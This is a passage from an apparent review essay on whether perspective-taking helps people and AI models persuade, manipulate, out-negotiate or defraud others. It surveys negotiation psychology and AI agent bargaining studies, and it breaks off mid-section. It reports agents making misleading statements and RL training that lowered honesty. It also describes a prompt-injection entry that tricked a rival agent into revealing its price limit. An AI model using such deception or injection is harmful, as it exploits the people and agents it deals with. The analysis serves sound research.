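# Perspective-taking as an offensive capability in AI persuasion and social engineering

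## What perspective-taking is and why it might help an attacker

Perspective-taking means working out what another person thinks, wants, knows or intends. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, as when a teacher guesses which step of a proof lost the class. The skill makes cooperation easier, but it also helps people bargain hard, lie well or steal, because someone who knows what a victim fears and what the victim has not yet found out can judge which pressure or lie is likely to work.

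Some AI researchers worry about the same skill in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, argued that the more accurately a model infers what people think, the greater the risk that it will manipulate, deceive or out-negotiate them, and named online scammers among those who might use this ability. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gave a similar warning about persuasion and exploitation. This intuitive worry combines several claims, and some could be false even if the others are true.

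### Understanding people and feeling for them

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes perspective-taking from empathy. It treats perspective-taking as the cognitive capacity to consider the world from someone else's viewpoint and so anticipate what that person will do, and empathy as an emotional response that connects one person to another's feelings. Everyday English and much research conflate the two. A con artist can work out that a widower is lonely without feeling sorry for him.

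The phrase "cognitive empathy" blurs this line. Street uses it to mean understanding how another person feels, as opposed to affective empathy, which is feeling it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry suggests that the phrase may mislead, since it often covers any way of knowing another mind. Someone who reads that a stranger has depression and infers that she is sad would then count as having cognitive empathy for her. It is clearer to reserve "empathy" for feeling with or for another person, and to treat the inference as perspective-taking. Even empathy in this narrower sense does not guarantee kindness, because sharing someone's distress can leave a person too overwhelmed to help.

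Theory of mind is the more general ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. Psychologists often test it with the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the child taking the test has to say where Sally will look. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in such tests. A child can pass without thinking about Sally's beliefs, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The child also only watches Sally and doesn't have to influence her.

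An attacker has to influence people as well as predict what they will do. Moore and colleagues use "planning theory of mind" for this further ability to use an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. In their example, a good persuader who wants someone to adopt a vegan diet first finds out whether that person cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking, and then picks the argument to fit. Similarly, a thief gains more from working out what to tell Sally so that she keeps looking in the basket than from just predicting that she will look there.

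### What an AI system holds about its user

A user model is what an AI system has stored or inferred about the person it is addressing. The stored part might be a saved name, old conversations or a file someone pasted in. The inferred part comes from the person's vocabulary, questions and assumptions in the conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, stress that an inferred user model describes who the model takes the user to be, which may not be who the user is. If a nurse asks about overdose thresholds for her work, a chatbot may take her for a patient. A researcher who extracted that user model perfectly would still learn something false about the nurse.

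User models also differ in what they contain. A profile records fairly stable facts such as age, job and city. A model of someone's mental state records, for example, that she thinks an offer ends tonight or is frightened of her landlord. *Mind Modeling* (2026), a proposal for building personalised systems on explicit guesses about mental states, contrasts the two approaches and warns that systems using the second may attribute beliefs the user never expressed, or act on shaky guesses in ways that influence the user. Mental states also go out of date quickly, so a deadline that a salesman can exploit on Monday may be useless to him by Wednesday.

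Personalisation means changing a message based on information about its recipient. A system can have a detailed user model and not use it to change its messages. Personalisation can also have no effect, as when junk mail includes the recipient's first name.

### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's belief or behaviour by communication, honest or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful form of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the target free to reject them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues define deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is distinct from manipulation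 because it forcibly restricts a person's options. They hold that manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, which is one reason they measure how often a model attempts it (propensity) separately from how much people change (efficacy).

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) roughly sorts most of the candidates into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Nagging and guilt trips are neither hidden nor, usually, deceptive, yet most people call them manipulative. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may work by something other than reasoning, but it is not obviously manipulative. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition bears most directly on perspective-taking. For Rudinow, a manipulator influences someone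 by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. To play on a weakness, the manipulator must first have an idea of what it is. The first of the three groups, which covers influence that bypasses or impairs the target's reasoning, fits the AI research best, though its boundaries are vague.

Social engineering is deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. NIST, the US standards agency, adds in its *social engineering* glossary entry that the deceiver does this by gaining the victim's confidence and trust. Phishing is a digital form, in which the fraudster poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person, according to NIST's *phishing* entry. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular recipient. Plenty of social engineering involves no knowledge of the target. A fake parcel notice sent to a million phones will fool some people who are expecting a parcel.

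### The buyer who must travel tomorrow

A small bargaining example, based on two ideas from negotiation theory, shows how one piece of knowledge can serve quite different ends. A party accepts a deal only if it beats that party's best alternative to a deal, as *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) explains, and a more attractive alternative generally means more bargaining power. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* defines a party's reservation point as the point at which the alternative becomes preferable, and the bargaining range as the distance between the two parties' reservation points.

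Suppose a dealer is asking $10,400 for a used car. A trade buyer would pay him $8,000 for it, so that is his reservation point. A customer could buy a similar car elsewhere for $10,000, but not until next week. She has a long drive to make tomorrow, and if she leaves without this car she will have to hire one for $600. Her reservation point is therefore $10,600. The dealer doesn't know about the trip, so he assumes she can wait and puts her limit at $10,000. They agree on $9,000, halfway between his reservation point and his estimate of hers.

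Suppose he now learns that she must travel tomorrow. He could offer to deliver the car tonight, which would cost him $60 and save her a morning trip that she would pay $200 to avoid. She would have had to fetch the hire car too, so the trip does not change her starting position. If he charges $120 for delivery, they both gain. He could instead refuse to lower his price, knowing that she will pay it, or lie that every hire car in town is taken and add a $600 fee for same-day paperwork.

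| What the dealer does | Buyer pays | Dealer's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know about the trip | $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $2,600 |
| Offers delivery tonight | $9,120 | $1,060 | $1,680 | $2,740 |
| Refuses to lower the price | $10,400 | $2,400 | $200 | $2,600 |
| Lies about the hire cars | $11,000 | $3,000 | −$400 | $2,600 |

Delivery makes the total larger, which negotiation researchers call creating value. Holding the price moves $1,400 from her to the dealer without changing the total, which they call claiming value. The lie also moves money to the dealer, but an honest dealer could never push her past her reservation point, because she would walk out. The lie changes what she thinks her alternative is, so she pays $400 more than walking out would have cost her. The dealer knows which lie to tell because he knows about the trip; a customer with a free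 week would not care whether there were any hire cars.

These uses can be combined. The dealer could deliver the car tonight and charge $10,600 in total, leaving her with the same $200 as before and keeping the rest of the gain. So an experiment can show that well-informed negotiators earn more money without showing whether the other side lost by it.

Holding the price may still wrong her if it exploits her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and allows that both parties may benefit. It recounts a similar case from John Locke, who thought it unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Locke considered the market price just, so by his standard the dealer may hold out for $10,000, and only the last $400 is objectionable. He has not manipulated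 her in the sense of impairing her reasoning, though, because she still reasons well even if she dislikes the conclusion.

The dealer doesn't need to be certain about the trip for the knowledge to be useful. If he holds at $10,400 and is wrong about the trip, she buys the other car and he gains nothing. Settling at $9,000 gains him $1,000 either way. If the trip is real with probability *p*, holding firm earns him $2,400 × *p* on average, which is more than $1,000 whenever *p* is above about 42 percent. A fraudster faces the same choice with different figures. If the generic message rarely works, he loses little by acting on a poor guess about the target.

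### The argument in four premises

The claim under test is that AI models become more dangerous persuaders and fraudsters by forming a picture of the person they address. This claim rests on four premises.

1. Understanding a target helps people exploit that target.
2. AI models can form such an understanding of the people they address.
3. Models use that understanding, and it moves people more than a good generic message would.
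4. The advantage carries over to real fraud and manipulation.

The first premise is about human beings, and it gives a reason to expect the others to hold. The argument could hold without it, since a machine might exploit what it knows about people even if people are bad at doing so. The third premise matters most. If it is false, a model may still be very persuasive because of its fluency, knowledge or persistence, but hiding personal information from it would do little to protect anybody.

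Good evidence for the first premise would come from experiments that randomly assign people to take the other side's perspective, or to receive true information about the other side, and then measure what each side gets. Correlations are weaker evidence. If skilled liars score well on theory-of-mind tests, both abilities may come from general intelligence or from practice with people. The premise would be doubtful if perspective-takers earned more only by increasing the total, as with the delivery, or if understanding the other side made people treat them more leniently.

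To support the second, researchers need to compare what a model infers about real people with the truth, including people who do not fit the stereotype their vocabulary suggests. Tests of belief reasoning are also useful, provided that the model still passes when the story is slightly reworded. Failure on reworded stories would suggest that the model has learned the stories and not the reasoning. Finding a user model inside the system is limited evidence because, as Holmov and colleagues describe, the inferred user can differ from the actual one.

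A model can persuade people with memorised arguments, stock rhetoric or facts they had not heard, as Moore and colleagues observe, without attending to the particular listener, so persuasive success alone does not establish the third premise. A better test is the gain from target knowledge, which is the success rate of an influence attempt that uses true information about the target minus the success rate of the same attempt without it. If 12 in 100 people fall for a tailored message and 10 in 100 fall for an equally polished generic one, the gain is two percentage points. If the tailored message were instead compared with a clumsy template that fools 3 in 100, the apparent gain would be nine points, but seven of those would come from better writing. A third group, whose messages use somebody else's details, would show whether the information has to be true or only has to look personal. If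 careful comparisons of this kind kept finding a gain near zero, that would be evidence against the premise.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, partly because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants. Experiments have to use small stakes and stand-ins instead, and moving a few points on an opinion scale is very different from wiring money to a stranger. The best evidence would come from outside the laboratory, such as passwords given up, money lost, and records of what criminals do with these systems and what it costs them. It would count against the premise if personal details made wary people more suspicious, or if extra clicks didn't lead to extra losses. So would finding that fraud is limited by something else, such as getting past spam filters or moving stolen money, where understanding the victim doesn't help.

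## Negotiation and what understanding the other side wins

Negotiation is a convenient test of whether understanding people helps to exploit them, because researchers can set what each side wants and count what each side gets. Galinsky and colleagues ran three such studies with MBA students. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Pays to Know Your Opponent* publicised them as showing that negotiators succeed with the head, not the heart. The scores don't show that perspective-takers win at the other side's expense, although the word "opponent" suggests it.

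### Selling a service station

Galinsky and colleagues first paired 70 students as buyers and sellers of a service station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not settle on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could agree on a lower price with a job attached, if they learned enough about each other to think of it. Twenty-four of the 35 pairs reached such a deal.

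A week later the students answered questionnaires about how readily they take other people's perspectives and feel for others. Pairs with higher perspective-taking scores were more likely to have found the deal (p = .050), and pairs with higher empathy scores were somewhat less likely (p = .098). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were none, and psychologists usually want it below .05. When the researchers looked at each role separately, only the buyer's perspective-taking mattered, perhaps because the buyer has to draw out the seller's plans. The evidence is thin because the analysis fitted eight characteristics to 35 outcomes, and students who had reached a clever deal may have rated themselves as more perceptive.

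A second study, with 152 students and the same service station, is more informative because Galinsky and colleagues told the buyers what to think about. Some buyers were to consider the seller's thoughts and interests, some the seller's feelings, and the rest only their own role. Pairs reached a deal 76 percent of the time when the buyer considered the seller's thoughts, 54 percent when the buyer considered feelings, and 39 percent when the buyer focused on the role. With about 25 pairs in each group, the difference between the thoughts and role groups is fairly convincing (p = .01), but the difference between the thoughts and feelings groups could be chance (p = .089). The researchers also asked the feelings group only to imagine what the seller felt, not to share it, so this was not a clean test of empathy.

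The perspective-takers mostly rescued a sale that both sides wanted, and the sellers did not suffer for it. On a seven-point scale, sellers rated their satisfaction with how the buyer treated them at 5.0 when the buyer had focused on the buyer's own role, 5.7 when the buyer had taken their perspective, and 6.3 when the buyer had thought about their feelings.

### Trading across issues

Only the third study could have shown exploitation, because Galinsky and colleagues counted each side's points separately. In 73 pairs, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues. Their interests were directly opposed on two issues, such as salary, and they wanted the same thing on two others, such as a job in San Francisco. The other four mattered more to one side than to the other. For example, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and these values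 were reversed for vacation time.

Suppose the candidate and recruiter split the bonus and vacation issues down the middle, with points falling evenly between the extremes. Each side gets 2,000 points on the issue it cares about more and 800 on the other, for a total of 2,800. If the candidate instead takes the full bonus and accepts the recruiter's short vacation, each gets 4,000. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. Neither side has to be generous, but someone has to notice that the other side ranks the issues differently.

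The researchers again gave one side, this time the recruiters, three different instructions.

| What the recruiter considered | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs reaching the maximum of 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own role only | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

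Perspective-taking raised the total by 1,189 points, of which the recruiters got 705 and the candidates 484. The recruiters' share of the total rose only from 50.3 to 51.2 percent. If they had been exploiting the candidates, the candidates' scores should have fallen or stayed flat. The result is much more like the used-car dealer who offers delivery than the one who refuses to lower his price.

The evidence is stronger for the larger total (p = .007) than for the recruiters' personal gain. Galinsky and colleagues report a p-value of .01 for that gain, but their test holds the candidate's points constant. Among recruiters whose candidates scored the same, one can score more than another only by enlarging the total, so the test largely repeats the finding about the total. With only about 20 perspective-taking pairs and individual scores that varied by more than 2,000 points, the raw gap of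 705 points is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Recruiters who thought about the candidate's feelings seem to have given points away. Their candidates scored 1,173 points more than candidates in the control group, while the recruiters scored slightly less than control recruiters, though that difference was not statistically significant. Galinsky and colleagues guess from this that the best position is to take the perspective of someone who already feels empathy for you. They did not test that pairing, which is closer to what a con artist with a sad story looks for than anything in the three studies.

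All three exercises also contained hidden value to discover, which made the benign result more likely. When two people haggle over a single price, they have nothing to trade, so learning about the other's limit can only help each of them claim more. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone lied to get points, although competition can tempt perspective-takers to cheat.

### When feelings are the better guide

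*When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013), by three of the same four researchers and a new colleague, again compared perspective-taking with empathy, using games that reward different kinds of understanding. In one, a war game played over several rounds, players had to read an opponent's strategic intentions. People who habitually took others' perspectives did better at both claiming and creating value, while empathy predicted neither. This comes closer than the MBA exercises to showing that understanding an adversary helps someone beat them, but the result is a correlation, so strategic talent could explain both the habit and the higher scores.

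The result reversed in a coalition game, where players had to work out how strongly the others were attached to one another. Empathy, whether habitual or induced by the researchers, helped more than perspective-taking. This may be because, in a final study, perspective-takers were more accurate about what other people thought, and empathisers were more accurate about what they felt. A fraudster trying to learn which relatives an old man trusts faces a task more like the coalition game. Gilin told Scientific American that people can train both abilities and that complicated dealings usually call for both.

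The 2013 paper extends the earlier work but is not an independent replication, because the two teams overlap heavily. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that perspective-taking helps human negotiators find deals and increase their total value, and weaker evidence that it helps them take more from the other side.

### What AI negotiators work out about each other

With AI models on both sides, researchers can run a negotiation thousands of times, give one side the other's private information, and check what each side has worked out. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an exercise much like the one with the recruiter and the candidate. Agents from two families of language models negotiated 160 job offers and supply contracts. Each covered five issues, including some on which the sides could usefully trade concessions and one on which the same outcome was best for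 both.

The conversations read well and the agents agreed 96 percent of the time, but the deals were poor. The agents left 20.5 percent of the available joint value unclaimed, compared with about 17 percent for the MBA students who thought only about their own role and about 8 percent for the perspective-takers. This comparison is rough because the exercises differ. The agents failed to settle on the outcome that both sides wanted in 76.6 percent of deals, which is no better than picking at random among the packages both would accept.

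When Li and colleagues asked agents what their partners cared about most, the agents were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Their estimates of their partners' walk-away points were off by about 23 points on a 100-point scale, and their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

Some of the correct answers were not really inferences. Li and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a model that had taken no part in them and changed only the model's own payoffs. It correctly named the partner's top priority 67 percent of the time when its priorities matched the partner's, but only 52 percent of the time when they were opposed, even though the transcripts were the same. Its answers partly reflected its own priorities, much as people often assume that others want what they want.

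An agent can also discover what someone will pay without knowing much about them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the best sellers opened far above cost and conceded gradually over several rounds. Buyers who conceded quickly revealed how much they would pay, and paid more than buyers who resisted. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyer agents with bigger budgets bargained less hard, so a person who tells their own agent how much money they have may overpay even if the seller never learns the amount.

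### The informed side does worse

If an agent's main obstacle in negotiation were working out what the other side wants, telling it should help a great deal. To test this, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. Most of their analysis concerns Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model.

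Scores ranged from 0, where the agent would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is well beyond chance, and the seller's loss is borderline. When only the buyer had the list, neither score moved by more than chance would explain.

By the middle of the negotiation, the seller had usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly in its written reasoning, but it then treated them as requests. A seller who learns that a buyer badly wants a luxury interior can charge more for it, but these sellers tended to concede it without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its own preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents state,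 before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. The plans looked sensible, but the deals were no more efficient and more negotiations collapsed.

The same thing happens when the secret is a price limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each agent knew its own limit, and the researchers varied whether it also knew the other's exact limit or only the range it fell in. Bargaining theory predicts that when only one agent knows the other's exact limit, that agent will take most of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits. The table shows the share each side won when the other knew only the range.

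| Model on both sides | Seller not told buyer's limit | Seller told | Buyer not told seller's limit | Buyer told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

Knowledge of the target reduced every model's share of the surplus in both roles, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious figure and the informed agent gradually moved towards it.

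The informed agents got the smaller share even though they had a motive to mislead and were willing to do it, so honesty does not explain the result. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 for its rice called $1.95 a fair price. An AI judge scored the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means statements that are technically true but misleading.

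A plausible explanation is that developers train these models to be accommodating, and an accommodating assistant tends to provide what someone wants once it learns what that is. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Both were also artificial, with a model facing a copy of itself, and a person might open less boldly than the uninformed agents did.

### Training for profit

If an accommodating manner holds these agents back, training might remove it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most reward in practice rounds, in this case the agent's own profit. They trained one version as a buyer who knew the seller's limit, facing an untrained seller who did not know the buyer's. This buyer took 34 to 37 percentage points more of the surplus than the untrained version had.

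A version trained as an informed seller drove prices up. One of the two training methods pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer would have done better to walk away. The training did not reward dishonesty, but honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller. Each run needed eight GPUs for at most a day, which a small criminal business could afford.

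It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from using the other side's limit. The trained buyer also gained about 10 to 14 points when it did not know the seller's limit, so some of the improvement came from tougher bargaining in general. It gained more when it knew the limit, which suggests that it learned to use that information. But it had practised in exactly that set-up, and it may also have started from a lower base there, as informed buyers did with the other models. Comparing the trained buyer's share with and without the seller's limit, after equal practice in both conditions, would settle the question.

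Other results suggest that general-purpose models gain less from negotiating than they could. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller agent trained by reinforcement learning captured more of the available profit margin than GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although both closed many sales. It had learned to turn down weak offers, since each buyer would make only one deal. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models with Bayesian agents, programs that update explicit probabilities as evidence arrives. The Bayesian agents took the most surplus and made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected.

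### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Even without special training, a general-purpose model may beat a weaker one in negotiation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their real belongings, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel and carried out the trades from one of them. In two versions, each person had an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

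Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People with Haiku, the weaker agent, hardly noticed the disadvantage, and a victim who never learns that a better price was available has no reason to complain. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 in the middle, people with Haiku rated their deals at 4.06 and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

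Anthropic did not test whether Opus did better than Haiku because it understood the other side. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35. A higher opening price and some patience could explain a result like that.

The stronger model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Stronger models created more value and almost never signed a contract that lost money, while the weakest did so in 19.2 percent of cases. Within a company's range, the stronger model also tended to get the larger share, but this pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27 percent of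 the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker is a better predictor of who gains than its capability, which would be odd if the gains came mainly from reasoning about the other side. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where models ran a simulated business and haggled with suppliers, even the best bargainer, Claude Opus 4.7, never got prices down to the suppliers' costs.

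The instructions an agent receives also affect how well it negotiates. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people competed by writing prompts for agents, which then met in 180,098 negotiations. The researchers rated each prompt for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests, and for warmth, which included showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents claimed more per deal but caused more breakdowns. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even when treated coldly.

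Two entries used information about the other side quite differently. The overall winner's prompt told the agent to reason step by step before bargaining, which included assessing the other side's likely priorities. In an analysis of about 120,000 of the negotiations, the agent ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. These results are close to what the perspective-taking recruiters achieved. However, the prompt also called for other careful preparation and for hiding the agent's strategy, and nobody tested these parts separately.

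The entry that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, tricked the other agent into revealing its limit instead of inferring it. Its messages included an instruction for the other agent to write out its position, with the assurance, as MIT Sloan reports it, that the answer would "not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". It then met any offer worse than the revealed limit with a question from a hostage negotiator's handbook, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 4 percent. This agent did profit from knowing the other side's limit, because it was prompted to hold out for what it had learned. Walsh notes that people would probably see through such a request, so an attacker who wanted a person's limit would have to infer it or use a subtler deception.

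## Cheating, deception and fraud between people

Researchers did not count lies in the negotiation experiments with MBA students, so the results cannot show whether perspective-taking makes people less honest. Thinking about a rival might make someone more willing to cheat, and it might also make someone who already wants to cheat better at it. The second effect matters more for fraud, because a fraudster already has the motive.

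### Expecting the other side to cheat

People dividing something scarce tend to think they deserve more than their share. *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) tested whether considering the other people involved would correct this. In one experiment, described in the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, participants in a cookie-baking contest had to divide high-quality chocolate chips. Half considered only how much it would be fair for them to take. The other half thought about what would be fair for others and wrote down a fair amount for each party. Those who had considered everyone named a smaller fair share for themselves than the first group did, but then took more chips.

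Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. They explain that when people think about their rivals, they consider how selfish those rivals are likely to be and take more in response. Suppose four bakers share the chips and one of them thinks a quarter each is fair. She can safely take her quarter if she expects the other three to do the same, but if she expects each of them to take a third, nothing will be left for her unless she gets in first. Her forecast can therefore change what she does even if her view of fairness stays the same. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings, as this explanation would predict.

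The forecast may also be wrong. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report in *Perspective Mistaking* that in competitive negotiations run by Epley and colleagues, people who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. They were partly defending themselves against greed that wasn't there. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) warn in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* that perspective-taking, a common method of resolving conflicts, can backfire in this way.

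Taking extra chips is selfish but not dishonest, whereas *From Glue to Gasoline* (Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues, 2013) tested dishonesty directly in four experiments. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, 70 MBA students recalled someone they had either competed or cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Half considered how they themselves would approach the negotiation, and half imagined what tactics the other person would use. Imagining the other person's tactics made students who had recalled a competitor more willing to use ethically questionable tactics themselves, but made no difference for those who had recalled a collaborator.

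Another experiment tested whether 233 MBA students would actually cheat, rather than asking about their willingness on a questionnaire. After the same exercise, they had four minutes to solve four scrambled words and then reported how many they had solved. Two of the words had no solution, so anyone who claimed more than two was lying. Perspective-takers exaggerated more if they had recalled a competitor than if they had recalled a collaborator.

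In a third experiment, an online game, players decided how many of their own points to put into a shared pool and could lie to a counterpart about how many they had to begin with. A player with ten points who claimed to have six, for example, could put in three and appear to have given half. The Program on Negotiation's *Will you behave ethically?* reports that 91 of 358 participants lied about their allocation. When the researchers portrayed the counterpart as competitive, participants who had imagined what the counterpart would contribute and why were much more likely to lie than those who had focused on their own plans.

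Pierce and colleagues suggest that people cheat to protect themselves from being cheated. The points game supports this best, because its instructions did not mention tactics. In the experiment with 70 students, the instruction to imagine a competitor's tactics may just have given people the idea of using dirty tricks. Cheating on the scrambled-word task is harder to explain as self-defence, because exaggerating a score gives no protection against a rival who is not there. Perhaps imagining a ruthless competitor also makes cheating seem more normal.

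Perspective-taking does not seem to hold people back from cheating either. In correlational research on negotiators, people with more empathy were more likely to disapprove of misrepresenting facts or faking emotions to manipulate an opponent, but people who habitually took others' perspectives were not. This fits the idea of a callous manipulator who understands a victim's distress and does not mind it. However, personality studies of people high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use others) have found weak empathy more consistently than any special talent for reading people. A con artist of ordinary perceptiveness who doesn't care about the victim can do a great deal of harm, so the fact that callous manipulators exist is weak evidence of how much perspective-taking adds to their success.

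### What lying requires

Ability is easier to see in small children, because some of them do not yet lie even when it would benefit them. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied 42 children aged about three who had told the truth ten times out of ten in a hiding game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game. A child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and picked whichever cup the child pointed to. A child who won ten sweets could keep a favourite sticker, but could win a sweet only by pointing to the wrong cup.

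The researchers randomly assigned the children to six sessions of either theory-of-mind training or lessons about physical concepts. In one training task, a child saw a pencil box, guessed that it held pencils, and found that it held something else. The child then had to say what someone who had not looked inside would expect to find. Afterwards, the trained children were more likely to lie in the hiding game than the control group, and the difference lasted more than a month. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that lying also increased in the control group over repeated tests. The trained children still lied more.

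Because the children were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the training caused the lying. Both groups wanted the sticker equally, so the training probably gave the children an ability, or at least an idea, that they had lacked. It is less clear which part of the training had this effect. An adult who opens a pencil box with no pencils in it is also showing a child how a container can fool someone, and the children then played a game about hidden objects. Learning to deceive also seems to improve theory of mind, since children who learned to deceive in the hiding game later did better on theory-of-mind tests.

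The same sort of training that helped three-year-olds win sweets also helped older children tell kind lies to spare someone's feelings. Gao and colleagues studied 66 children aged nine and ten, none of whom had pretended to like a disappointing present at the start. In four weekly lessons, half of them discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffing and jokes, including what a character could say to change another character's mind. Two weeks later, they were more likely than the control group to tell a kind lie about a bad present, but the difference had gone by six months. Each group learned as a single class with its own teacher, so the teachers may account for some of the result.

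Outside training experiments, the link between theory of mind and lying is modest, with small positive correlations in two meta-analyses cited by Gao and colleagues. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reviews earlier work in which children who understand that someone can hold a false belief tell more lies. Keeping a lie consistent under further questions goes with the harder skill of understanding what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Yet in one of the studies it covers, preschoolers who scored higher on theory of mind were less likely to cheat at a guessing game, so being better able to lie does not necessarily make a child more inclined to cheat.

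People can also deceive without working out what the victim believes. The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* covers a study in which six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults succeeded at a deception game, but only two of those six could correctly say where their opponent would look for the object. The others may have learned only that pointing to the wrong place wins. Similarly, a swindler can reuse a story that has worked on other people without thinking about why it worked. Understanding beliefs probably still helps, because another study in the review found that autistic children and adolescents who had theory-of-mind training deceived better afterwards than those who had none.

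### Imagining and asking

Almost every adult already has the understanding that Ding and colleagues taught, so if perspective-taking makes adults better at exploiting people, it presumably does so by giving them a more accurate picture of a particular person. About two-thirds of the 336 people Eyal and colleagues surveyed predicted that trying to take another person's perspective would raise scores on various tests of reading other people.

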